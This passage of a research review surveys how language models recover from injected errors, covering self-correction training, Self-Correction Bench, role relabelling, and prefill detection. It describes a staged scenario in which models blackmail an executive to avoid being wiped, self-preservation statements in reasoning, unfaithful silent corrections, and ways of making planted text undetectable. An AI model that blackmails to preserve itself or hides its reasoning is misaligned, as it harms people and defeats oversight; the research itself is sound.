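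Language models can write convincing errors in some settings, but these errors may not be representative. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), human judges mistook 164 of 196 faulty programs written by a language model for students' work. They also rated these programs more plausible on average than real students' programs (4.27 versus 3.78). But the model's bugs were less varied. Faulty conditions made up 46.4% of them and off-by-one and similar boundary errors another 21.9%, whereas 28.3% of the students' programs fitted none of the named categories. The judges favored errors that looked like a single textbook misconception. Researchers who check injected errors by asking people whether they look real could therefore mistake convincing errors for representative ones.

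### Real errors that are still off-policy

The training may have failed to transfer because the errors were artificial or because they were off-policy. An earlier study, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), helps separate the two explanations because none of its errors were artificial. Models attempted each problem twice. Before the second attempt, they were told to fix any error in the first, but not whether there was one.

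In one study, researchers collected wrong answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of maths problems, paired them with correct ones, and trained the model to turn the wrong answers into the correct ones. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by its original version, but worse at correcting the first attempts it now produced. Its accuracy on the first attempt hardly changed (52.6% before training and 52.4% after), which suggests that training had not simply removed the easy errors and left the hard ones. So even real errors can be a poor guide to how well a model corrects its current ones if they come from an earlier version of that model.

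Their coding results suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Before paired training, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 47.3% of the faulty programs in a set written by another model, PaLM 2. Training raised this to 59.8%. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, the model wrote and then revised its own programs. Revision raised its accuracy by 3.0 points before training but lowered it by 1.8 points afterwards. The model also repaired fewer of its own wrong programs, down from about 17% to 10%, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, so this is a drop from 13 programs to 7. The PaLM 2 test also used the same family of problems as the training data, and every program in it was faulty, so the model could not break a correct one.

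Practising on its own current errors did not solve the problem by itself. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, it learned to give the best first answer it could and then leave it alone. Their method, SCoRe, works against this in two stages. The first rewards good second attempts while keeping first attempts close to those of the original model. The second rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of

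α · (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. Fixing a wrong answer earns the bonus, and spoiling a right one costs the same amount.

With SCoRe, accuracy on the maths problems rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second, whereas the untrained model's accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. The improvement depended on more than training on the model's own errors. It shrank from 4.4 points to 2.6 without the bonus and to 2.2 without the first stage. It also shrank to 2.2 when Kumar and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning in the second stage with supervised training on successful corrections.

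Another option is to apply the masked loss of Wu and colleagues to the model's own mistakes, as *Reflective Recovery* (2026) does. A pilot in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) gives reason for caution. A teacher with access to the solution wrote corrections that continued from an identified error, and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters trained on the corrections that passed a check. The models became better at predicting such corrections, but after 48 updates they solved fewer problems from the point of error than models without this extra training. The pilot tested them on only 25 and 20 questions.

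### Artificial errors that helped

Artificial errors can help in training, especially if they are introduced early. Ye and colleagues trained models from scratch on computer-generated maths problems, where the usual mistake is to start calculating a quantity before knowing the values it depends on. They inserted this mistake at random, followed by a marker telling the model to go back. On the hardest problems in one set, accuracy rose from 78% without inserted mistakes to 94% when each step had a 50% chance of one, even though the total amount of training text was the same. The errors did not need to be masked during training.

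Adding such data later with a method that adjusts only a small part of the model did not significantly help, but retraining the whole model did help, given enough data. The timing of training could therefore explain some of the difference from Wu and colleagues' work. The task may also matter, since the inserted mistake was the kind the models made most often. Ye and colleagues measured final accuracy, so the gain may come partly from the models making fewer mistakes rather than correcting more of them.

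*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) trained models with reinforcement learning on conversations that already contained wrong answers. For multiple-choice questions, these were wrong options picked at random. With three planted mistakes in the conversation, Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 69.0% of a set of questions about people's thoughts and intentions after this training, compared with 48.5% after the same training without planted errors. But such gains did not reliably carry over to the model's own repeated attempts. Nam and colleagues argue that the training teaches a model to keep its usual accuracy despite a misleading context, which helps little on problems it can't solve even without that context.

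### A direct comparison in document retrieval

None of these studies compares training a model on artificial errors with training the same model on its own errors, with everything else held equal. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a document retriever, a model with 0.6 billion parameters that finds evidence for questions needing two to four passages. At each step, the retriever reads the question and the passages found so far, then picks the next one. A wrong passage stays in its input for all later steps. Normally, such a retriever trains only on histories in which every earlier passage was correct.

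Qiu and colleagues kept half of the training histories correct and varied the other half. For the real errors, they ran a retriever on the training questions and recorded the histories it reached, as in DAgger. For the artificial errors, a script inserted wrong but related passages into correct histories, matching the number of wrong passages in the retriever's histories. The table gives the share of 1,000 test questions for which all the necessary passages were among the first five.

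| Other half of the training histories | All evidence found |
|---|---|
| Correct passages only | 44.6% |
| Artificial errors, inserted once | 47.9% |
| Artificial errors, new ones in every round | 47.1% |
| Real errors, collected once | 48.4% |
| Real errors, new sample from the same collection in every round | 47.0% |
| Real errors, collected again from the current retriever in every round | 50.5% |

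Training on artificial errors produced over half of the full gain. Training on real errors collected once did better by only five questions. Only errors that were updated as the retriever learned did clearly better, which suggests that being on-policy mattered more than being natural. In work on agents that use software tools, *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) also argues for generating errors during training, because a fixed collection stops matching the model's current mistakes.

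The size of that last advantage is uncertain because each row comes from a single training run. When Qiu and colleagues repeated the best method with five other random seeds, it averaged 49.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. With that average, its lead over errors collected once would shrink from 2.1 points to 0.9 if the other rows stayed the same. Some of the benefit also came from the wrong passages that the retriever learned to reject, which differed between histories. When Qiu and colleagues drew these passages from the same pool for every history of a question, the gain over correct histories fell from 5.9 points to 3.8.

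In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues measured recovery more directly. They took 3,403 histories from the retriever trained on correct passages and checked how often different retrievers picked a missing passage next. When the history was clean, the original retriever succeeded 67.0% of the time, and the one trained on its own current errors 69.0%. After one wrong passage, the rates were 25.0% and 35.8%, and after two or more, 14.5% and 29.2%. Training on errors collected once achieved most of this improvement, with rates of 32.2% after one wrong passage and 25.1% after two or more. The test did not include the retriever trained on artificial errors, so it can't show whether that retriever's better overall score came from better recovery from real mistakes.

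They also deleted the wrong passages from the histories that contained them. This raised the original retriever's success rate from 20.8% to 32.1%, but it raised the rate of the retriever trained on its own current errors by only 2.2 points, from 33.1% to 35.3%. The second retriever had largely learned to work around wrong passages. That is enough in this task because there is nothing to undo, as with the running totals of Sinha and colleagues.

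## The same error presented as the model's own or as someone else's

The studies of training changed the errors that a model faced. Other researchers keep the wording of an error the same and change only who appears to have made it. A chat model receives its record as a series of messages, each labelled with a role: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model's own turns, and "tool" for whatever a tool returned. A researcher can therefore make a mistake look like the model's own by putting it in an assistant message.

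### Self-Correction Bench

When a model leaves an error standing, it may lack the knowledge to correct it, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui built Self-Correction Bench to tell these apart. The benchmark has three sets of errors:

- 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, for example that 1 + 1 is 3.
- 1,313 grade-school word problems. A language model took a correct solution, introduced one mistake at a chosen step, and carried it through to a wrong answer.
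- 448 wrong solutions to competition problems. These come from PRM800K, a collection of solutions that a language model wrote and people checked step by step.

The competition errors are therefore natural, though another model made them. In one, that model is counting the ways to seat five Democrats, five Republicans and one independent around a table with each party sitting together. It counts 60 ways to order the five Democrats instead of 120, makes the same mistake with the Republicans, and gets 7,200 arrangements instead of 28,800.

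Each error appears in two forms. In the external form, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong solution, and the model replies. In the internal form, the user's message contains only the question. The wrong solution is a prefill in the model's own turn. Another language model then judges whether the tested model reached the right answer. If A_ext and A_int are the shares of errors corrected in each form, the blind-spot rate is

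blind spot = (A_ext − A_int) / A_ext.

The rate is zero if authorship makes no difference and 100% if the model corrects errors only when they seem to be the user's. It averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models that don't reason before answering. The table shows the average share of errors corrected. The last column gives the results when Tsui added "Wait" after the wrong solution in the model's turn.

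| Errors | In the user's message | In the model's turn | In the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Competition problems | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model from 2025, had blind spots of 57%, 33% and 34% on the three sets.

The blind spot rate can exaggerate small differences because it is a ratio. On competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 18.1% of errors in the user's message and 2.0% in its own turn, which is a gap of 16 percentage points but a blind spot of 89%. Also, a model replying to a user has to write something, whereas a model at the end of its own finished solution can stop. Some of the blind spot may come from this difference rather than from who appears to have made the error.

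### Prompting, steering and reasoning

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that the models usually had the knowledge they needed. The result also shows how much a measured recovery rate can depend on where a researcher cuts off the record. On word problems, adding "Wait" raised the correction rate from 18.3% to 79.6%, while "But" or "However" raised it to about 60%. Every solution in the benchmark is wrong, so these scores include no penalty for abandoning a right answer.

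In the latest version of the work, Tsui also changes an error's apparent author through activation steering, which alters a model's internal activations while it processes text. Tsui identified a direction in those activations that separates an error in the user's message from the same error in the model's turn, then pushed the activations towards the user's side. At the strongest setting, the share of internal errors corrected on word problems rose from 1.9% to 31.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 19.0% to 60.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Pushing equally hard in a random direction had almost no effect. Llama sometimes opened a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as if answering someone else's message.

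This is good evidence that the models' handling of authorship causes part of the gap. It doesn't explain the whole gap, because both models still corrected fewer errors than when the user appeared to have made them (65.2% for Llama and 89.5% for Qwen). "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

Models that reason before answering had a small blind spot or none, and some corrected slightly more errors in their own turn. The Qwen3 models allow a fairly clean comparison because their reasoning can be switched on or off. Qwen3-14B corrected an average of 11.7% of internal errors across the three sets with reasoning off and 84.3% with it on. With reasoning off, adding "Wait" raised the average to 86.8%.

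Training data may explain the difference. People rarely write demonstrations in which they make a mistake and then correct it, but written reasoning is full of such corrections. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 samples of reasoning, over 98% of them not about mathematics, and the model's blind spot fell by 76%. On word problems, its correction rate rose from 1.9% to 36.3% for internal errors but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% for external errors. Many current agents run on reasoning models, so the 64.5% average is probably much too high for them.

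### Errors the models really made

None of the three sets contains a tested model's own mistakes. Tsui therefore took three small models' wrong answers from existing collections and showed each model its own answers as if they were the user's. For two of the models, the results can be compared with the benchmark's. Every row of this table covers errors presented as the user's.

| Errors | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
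|---|---|---|
| Word problems, mistakes written by a language model | 65.2% | 89.5% |
| Competition problems, another model's real mistakes | 18.1% | 57.6% |
| Maths problems, the model's own real mistakes | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| The same, without the two hardest groups of problems | 12.4% | 12.5% |

Both models corrected far fewer of their own mistakes than of the artificial ones, even though the two kinds appeared to have the same author. This gap matters more for studies of recovery than the blind spot does, because a test that used the artificial word-problem errors would have greatly overstated how well these models correct their own mistakes on harder problems.

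The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the error's origin, though, because the model's own errors tend to come from problems it finds harder, as in Wu and colleagues' comparison. Llama's rates for another model's mistakes and its own are fairly close once the hardest problems are left out (18.1% and 12.4%).

The blind-spot formula isn't useful for these errors because the models had left all of them uncorrected, which makes A_int zero by construction. Tsui instead estimates that the models had the knowledge to catch at least 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they made, depending on the model and the collection. This estimate may be slightly too high, since some corrections could come just from trying the problem again.

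### Moving a wrong claim to another role

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested more of the roles that occur in agents' records. Their agents write intermediate reasoning in marked thought blocks. The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers recorded an agent's reasoning on a problem and inserted a wrong claim as a new thought, such as 5 × 16 = 96.
2. The agent continued for two turns, and the researchers kept the problem only if it left the claim uncorrected.
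3. They told the agent to audit its reasoning and explicitly identify any wrong intermediate result. In the baseline, they added nothing else. In the other conditions, they first showed the claim again, as a user message, as the output of a calculator tool, or in a block labelled "memory" inside a system message.
4. A language model judged whether the agent explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

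The claim was identical to the last byte in every condition. Chen and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. At least one of the new roles produced a statistically significant increase in 10 of them, and the significant increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. After a correction for the large number of comparisons, 9 of the 12 combinations still had one. These are four of the combinations, with the share of problems on which the agent rejected the claim:

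| Model and task | Thought only | Shown again by user | Shown again by tool | Shown again as memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0.0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0.0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B, maths | 76.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

The last model, which reasons before it answers, already rejected most of the claims in its own thoughts, and none of its increases was significant. But reasoning doesn't always remove the effect. Qwen3-30B with reasoning switched on rejected 53.3% of claims at first and 83.3% when they reappeared as memory.

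No single role worked best across all combinations; the memory label led in seven and the user message in five. Starting the user's message with "Wait" usually didn't help, unlike in Tsui's experiment, where the word appeared in the model's own turn.

### Repetition, boundary or role

Relabelling a claim shows it to the model a second time, and the repetition alone may draw attention to it. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-72B on the maths problems by varying how the second copy appeared.

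| Second copy of the claim | Claim rejected |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| In another thought block | 23.3% |
| In square brackets | 33.3% |
| After the word "NOTE" | 36.7% |
| Between meaningless tags, with no role | 40.0% |
| In a system message, with a nonsense tag | 30.0% |
| In a system message, tagged "note" | 50.0% |
| In a system message, tagged "retrieved" | 63.3% |
| In a system message, tagged "memory" | 70.0% |

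Repetition alone had little effect. Separating the claim from the surrounding text added 17 to 23 points, and the full memory label added another 30. Chen and colleagues attribute those 30 points to the role, but the nonsense tag, placed in the same system role, did no better than a pair of brackets, so the tag's meaning seems to matter more than the role. A word such as "memory" or "retrieved" marks the text as stored information, which the model may be more likely to check than its own reasoning. These controls covered only one model and 30 problems, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

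Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the models can check the claim but don't treat part of their own reasoning as something separate to accept or reject. General warnings did not help much, and Qwen2.5-72B's rejection rate fell from 16.7% to 3.3% when the researchers told it that its earlier thoughts might contain errors.

### Rejecting a claim and getting the answer right

The large increases are in explicit rejection, a strict measure of recognition. None of the new roles significantly changed the share of right answers. In the baseline, Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered 76.7% of the maths problems and Llama-3.3-70B 70.0%, although they had rejected the wrong claim in only 16.7% and 0.0% of cases. They had often recalculated the right value without mentioning the mistake. For Llama, the memory label produced the most rejections and the fewest right answers (56.7%), while the tool label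 produced hardly any rejections and the most right answers (86.7%). Ranking these two conditions by admissions of error would therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by right answers.

Tsui scored final answers and still found a large effect. One likely reason is that the models in Self-Correction Bench were not told to look for errors, whereas every agent in Chen and colleagues' main experiment was. A separate test by Chen and colleagues fits this explanation. They inserted a wrong claim into maths problems that Qwen2.5-72B had originally solved, and used a neutral prompt. The model adopted the claim as its final answer 83.3% of the time when it appeared in the model's own thoughts, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from the user, a tool or memory. When the model was instructed to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the rate for claims in memory rose to 70%.

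### Attribution and origin

These experiments isolate the effect of attributing an error to the model or to someone else, but they don't show whether it matters who actually produced the error. Chen and colleagues describe their results as about self-generated errors, but they inserted every wrong claim and report no test on mistakes the agents made themselves. A 72-billion-parameter model would seldom write that 5 × 16 is 96, so the claim is probably off-policy, and the model may even have detected that it had not generated the thought.

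Some evidence suggests that the effect of attributing an action to a model depends on whether the model produced it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) varied attribution and origin independently in models that rate actions for risk or correctness. The models were most lenient towards an action in their own turn when they had actually produced it, and telling a model that it was the author had little effect. If the same holds for recovery, studies that inject errors into the agent's turn would underestimate how readily the agent overlooks its own mistakes.

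### Where to put an injected error

In the trophy task, a researcher who wants the agent to order nine trophies instead of ten could put the wrong number in three places. The user could write that the invoice lists nine, which tests whether the agent checks what a person tells it. The tool that reads the invoice could return nine lines, which tests whether the agent checks its tools. Or the agent's own reasoning could contain a count of nine, which tests whether the agent checks its own reasoning. An agent could do well on one test and badly on another.

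Agents that use tools do seem to differ in this way. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?*, injected errors into 968 conversations and tested 12 models. The models reliably identified the user's mistakes but struggled with the assistant's. They also did much worse when the conversation appeared to be their own than when they reviewed someone else's. However, users and assistants make different kinds of mistakes, so the comparison between user and assistant errors is less controlled than Tsui's.

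The placement of an environment fault can also change what the agent does, as well as what it admits. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave models tool failures that called for different responses. The right response to a temporary failure was to repeat the call, but five of six models did so in at most 37% of cases when the error message stayed in the tool result. When the researchers deleted the failed call and described it in a note in the user's message instead, the same five models almost always responded correctly.

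But deleting the failed call caused another problem. When a failure was permanent, the right response was to stop and tell the user. Llama-3.3-70B did this in 95% of cases with the original tool message, but in only 2% when the researchers replaced the failed call with a note advising it to stop. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user turn, the model responded correctly in 100% of cases. So the effect of moving an error depends on what else in the record changes with it.

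How models respond to a faulty tool result also depends on whether the fault is explicit. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into 24 tasks and recorded whether six models treated the result as a problem. The models did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error message and 58.8% of trials with a plausible but wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault, partly because the tools produced errors of their own.

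Some injections are harder to classify because they change an action after the agent writes it. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), a program intercepts the agent's first tool call and replaces one detail, so that a request about London becomes one about Manchester. The agent wrote the correct request, so its only sign of the error is an answer about the wrong city. The altered action looks like the agent's mistake in the log of executed calls, but the test measures whether the agent checks what its tools return.

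Researchers also need to confirm that the error reaches the model. The standard message format for Gemma-3 has no tool role and drops tool messages without warning. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Gemma-3-12B had the same rejection rate in the tool condition as in the baseline, 30.0%, because it never received the second copy of the claim.

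## Handwritten text, resampled text and whether models can tell them apart

Moving an error from one role to another doesn't change its wording, which can also reveal who wrote it. A sentence that a researcher types into the model's turn may be unlike anything the model would write, and the model may react to that difference as well as to the mistake. Researchers have studied this by comparing handwritten insertions with text the model generates itself, and by asking models whether they wrote the text in their own turns.

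### Four sources for one sentence

Macar and colleagues made the first comparison in a staged office scenario. The model plays Alex, an assistant that handles a company's email. Emails in the inbox show that an executive plans to wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and is having an affair, and in some runs the model threatens to expose the affair. The researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that might deter it, such as an expression of doubt or a question about ethics, and measured how much the blackmail rate changed. They ran the same test on whistleblowing, where the model reports the executive's conduct to other people.

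Three of their four sources are off-policy: handwritten sentences, sentences from another model's reasoning, and sentences from the same model's reasoning in a different run. The fourth source is resampling, which produces on-policy sentences as follows:

1. Choose a position in a recorded chain of reasoning and delete everything from there on.
2. Have the model generate a batch of candidate sentences from the text that remains.
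3. Keep the candidates that express the intended meaning, such as doubt, using embeddings to judge similarity.
4. Insert one of them, let the model finish, and record the outcome.

The effects of all three kinds of off-policy sentence on the outcome clustered near zero. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases cut blackmail or whistleblowing by 100%. The main test used the five positions with the most influence on the outcome, but random positions gave similar results.

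Macar and colleagues also compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it. The table shows how often the model continued its earlier reasoning, including in a separate test on maths problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
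| Resampled | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the office scenarios, the models ignored handwritten sentences most often and resampled ones least. In maths, the order was reversed. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in maths depends less on its context. Many studies of injected errors use maths problems, so the office result may not apply to them.

The office result may also depend more on whether the inserted sentence is relevant than on who wrote it. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", responds directly to the plan before it, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere. Using the model's own word probabilities to help choose off-policy sentences did not make their effect match that of resampled ones, so sounding likely is not enough. None of the deterrent sentences was a mistake in a task, so the office experiments show how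 insertions affect a model's decisions but don't measure recovery.

### Resampling errors

Resampling can produce errors as well as doubts, so researchers can put a scripted error in exactly the same place as a resampled one. This removes the difference in difficulty that complicated the comparisons by Wu and colleagues and by Tsui.

The method takes many attempts when errors are rare. If the agent gets a step wrong with probability p, the researcher needs 1/p attempts on average to obtain one error, or 100 when p is 1%.

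Resampling can also produce an unrepresentative mix of errors. Suppose an agent gets one step wrong half the time and another 1% of the time, and that it recovers from an error whenever a fresh attempt at the step would have succeeded. If the two steps are equally common, the first accounts for 50 of every 51 errors in ordinary runs, and the agent recovers from about 51% of all errors. A researcher who collects equal numbers of errors from each step will measure a recovery rate of 74.5%. Each resampled error is on-policy, but the collection over-represents rare errors, which are the easiest to fix by trying again. Weighting each error by how often the agent makes it would correct this.

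### Ideas that come back

Replacing a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model may write the same thing again later. Macar and colleagues use a resilience score to measure how persistently the idea returns. They resample from the target sentence onwards and look for the new sentence closest to it in meaning. If the similarity is above a threshold, they count one round and resample again from that sentence. The score is the total number of rounds counted.

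Macar and colleagues found that statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", lasted only about one to four rounds, the fewest of any type. These statements also had little influence, since the distribution of outcomes barely changed in runs where the idea never returned. Statements of a plan were harder to remove, and removing them changed outcomes more.

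The same thing can happen when a researcher replaces a correct step with a wrong one. In the trophy task, suppose a script changes the agent's count from ten to nine before the agent reaches the shop. The order form requires a quantity, so the agent looks at the invoice again and enters ten. The agent entered the correct count because the task required one, and it may never have noticed the nine.

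### Ignoring an error and repairing it

A score based on the final result would count that run as a recovery, although the agent neither noticed nor repaired the mistake. If nine trophies had already been in the cart, ignoring the mistake would not have helped. Tests that put errors only in the record can therefore overstate how well an agent would cope with errors that change the environment.

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, distinguished explicit recoveries, in which a model identifies the error and goes on to the right answer, from silent ones, in which it reaches the right answer without mentioning any error. They took correct solutions to maths word problems by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, changed a number that the answer depended on, deleted everything after it and had the same model continue. They then read the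 continuations by hand.

All three models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. With the larger error, GPT-4 made more explicit recoveries and fewer silent ones, while Claude 3 Opus made slightly fewer explicit recoveries and many more silent ones. Counting only admissions of error would therefore make Claude look slightly worse on the larger errors, even though it reached the right answer more often.

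Silent recovery may occur largely because the errors are planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports finding silent corrections in unedited reasoning only where the model had probably seen the question in training. This is only a hint, because that study and the one by Yee and colleagues used different models and methods. Yee and colleagues did examine a sample of their models' own errors and saw similar behaviour, but they call for more work on natural errors.

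More recent models recover from planted errors very often. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models on problems that all nine had solved. They cut off each model's reasoning at one of five points, altered it and had the model continue eight times. A case counted as a success if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Most models came close to a perfect score, even after a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. But the models could still see the original question, which they were able to solve, so they could succeed by restarting the calculation.

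Signs of doubt are not a reliable measure of whether a model has recognized an error either. In one case, von Recum and colleagues added a correct step written by another model. The tested model responded with "Wait", checked the step and accepted it. If agents also doubt correct work when its wording is unfamiliar, a score based on signs of doubt, such as Hu and colleagues' recognition score, will count some of these reactions as recognition of an error.

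### Asking a model whether it wrote the text

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied whether models can distinguish text that someone else supplied or altered in their turns from text they produced themselves in the current conversation. They call this ability prefill awareness, and they measure detection and resistance. Detection means that the model, when asked, identifies some of its earlier text as not its own. Resistance means that it abandons the position in the planted text, whether or not it comments on the text.

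If a researcher plants a plan to take over the world, a model may reject it because of its content, so the rejection reveals little about whether the model recognised that it didn't write the text. Wang and colleagues therefore used trivial preferences, such as for indie or blockbuster games. They wrote 1,527 questions, asked each model every question in seven wordings, and kept only those it answered the same way all seven times. This left between 346 and 673 questions for each of the eight models.

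They then inserted text arguing for the other option, as the start of the model's reasoning, the opening words of its answer, or a complete earlier turn. Afterwards they asked the model whether anyone had inserted any of its text, and did not let it reason before replying.

Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 34% of the planted reasoning, 35% of the planted openings and 9% of the planted turns, and it never flagged its own untouched text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of the planted reasoning and 66% of the openings. Four other models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged almost nothing. These rates depend heavily on the question. When Wang and colleagues used the most effective version of the question, Opus 4.5 flagged 95% of the planted reasoning.

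### Separating content from authorship

To separate the two explanations, Wang and colleagues also planted text that argued for the option the model already preferred, and had other models rewrite the planted passages without changing the argument. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds of detection and resistance, where 1 means no effect.

| Model | Change to the planted text | Odds of detection | Odds of resistance |
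|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Argues against the model's preference | × 1.7 | × 32.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Another model's wording | × 4.7 | × 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Argues against the model's preference | × 3.7 | × 13.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Another model's wording | × 1.0 | × 0.6 |

For the Claude models, detection depended mostly on style, while resistance depended mostly on content. A second analysis of Opus 4.5, which accounted for differences between questions, found no clear effect of wording on resistance. The large effect of content partly results from how resistance is measured, because a model has to give up its own preference to resist an argument it agrees with.

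Detection and resistance often occurred separately. With planted reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted the text without flagging it in 25% of trials and flagged it but followed it in 11%. If a model doesn't report foreign text, that is therefore only weak evidence that the text didn't affect it.

The part of the study closest to error correction used moral judgements and statements about an AI's own conduct. One planted turn claimed that it was wrong to wake a niece for school. Opus 4.5 resisted 86.8% of planted reasoning in this set, compared with 48.7% for trivial preferences. But its accuracy at telling planted text from its own fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, where guessing would give 50%. When it objected openly, it usually attributed the problem to the question or to a mistake of its own, such as overthinking. So a model can reject a bad passage without identifying it as someone else's.

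### Clues in agents' records

Longer agent records contain other clues to authorship. Wang and colleagues showed models their own and other models' attempts at SWE-bench problems and asked who had written them. Some models, notably GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models, were more likely to attribute an attempt to themselves if it had succeeded. Recovery tests use records of work that has gone wrong, so a model may attribute its own record to another author because the work failed.

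In another case, the testing software inserted hidden formatting tags into some messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence of authorship, and removing them substantially changed its answers. Some takeover tests rewrite one agent's history in another's format, which could leave similar traces.

Imitating the tested model's style makes planted text harder to detect. Wang and colleagues had Opus 4.5 write the planted passages itself, first without examples and then with five examples of its ordinary responses. The three detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%, respectively. Researchers could use this technique when resampling would take too many attempts. But it makes only the wording more typical of the model, so the planted error can still be one the model would never make.

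### Evidence that models seldom notice

In other tests, models were much worse at detecting changes. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the reasoning samples they showed to four open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. When warned that someone might have edited the text, the models were usually only slightly better than chance at detecting whether it had changed. Without a warning, they performed at chance. They often failed to detect that half of their reasoning was missing, or that another model had written all of it.

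The models were also no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. Napa and colleagues conclude that any success came from a general ability to spot odd reasoning, not from knowledge of their own style. When told that someone had added an irrelevant step, the models located it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one set of questions. But they located a missing or paraphrased step only a few per cent of the time.

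These results are consistent with those of Wang and colleagues, who also found that open models were poor at detecting ordinary planted text. The Claude models did best in that study, but Napa and colleagues could not test such models because their providers don't let outsiders prefill the hidden reasoning. Even the Claude models rarely raised the subject unprompted. When Wang and colleagues replaced turns in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever said that the text was not theirs. A typical recovery test gives no hint of tampering, so an agent in one will seldom say that it suspects any.

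### Reactions a model doesn't report

A model can still react to foreign text without saying so. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this through the model's uncertainty. At each point, a language model assigns a probability p to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The entropy of these probabilities,

H = −Σ p log p,

is zero when the model is certain and grows as the probabilities spread out. Five chat models read answers to the same 20 questions, written by themselves and by each other. Every model had the lowest entropy on its own answers, so the effect can't be due to one model writing more predictable text. Across their experiments, entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and in a base model, meaning one without the later training that turns a text predictor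 into an assistant.

Part of the explanation is how surprising each token is. If the model gave a token probability p, its surprise is S = −log p. G. and Lindsey added tokens of varying surprise to a fixed text and found that the entropy of the next prediction changed roughly as

ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β,

where a and β are constants fitted to the data. A token more surprising than the model expected therefore makes its next prediction less certain. Steering the model's internal activations towards higher surprise also raised entropy, which suggests that surprise causes the change.

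An off-policy error is by definition surprising to the model, so it should make the model less certain about what comes next. That uncertainty might help the model abandon the wrong path or lead it to make new errors. G. and Lindsey tested neither possibility.

They also tested whether Llama-3.1-70B could report a prefill. They used eight pairs of requests, each with an open request, such as "Think of a food", and a specific one, such as "Describe haggis". They took the first few words of the model's answer to the specific request ("Haggis is") and placed them at the start of its answer to the open one. They told the model that there was a 50% chance of a prefill, and asked it to answer the request and then say whether its answer had been prefilled.

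Short prefills reliably triggered detection in five of the eight pairs, where the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. G. and Lindsey then replaced the model's stored internal results for the open request with those for the specific one, without changing the visible text. The probability fell below 0.01 in four of the five pairs and to 0.16 in the fifth. The reverse replacement produced false alarms in all eight pairs, though in some pairs only at certain points in the answer.

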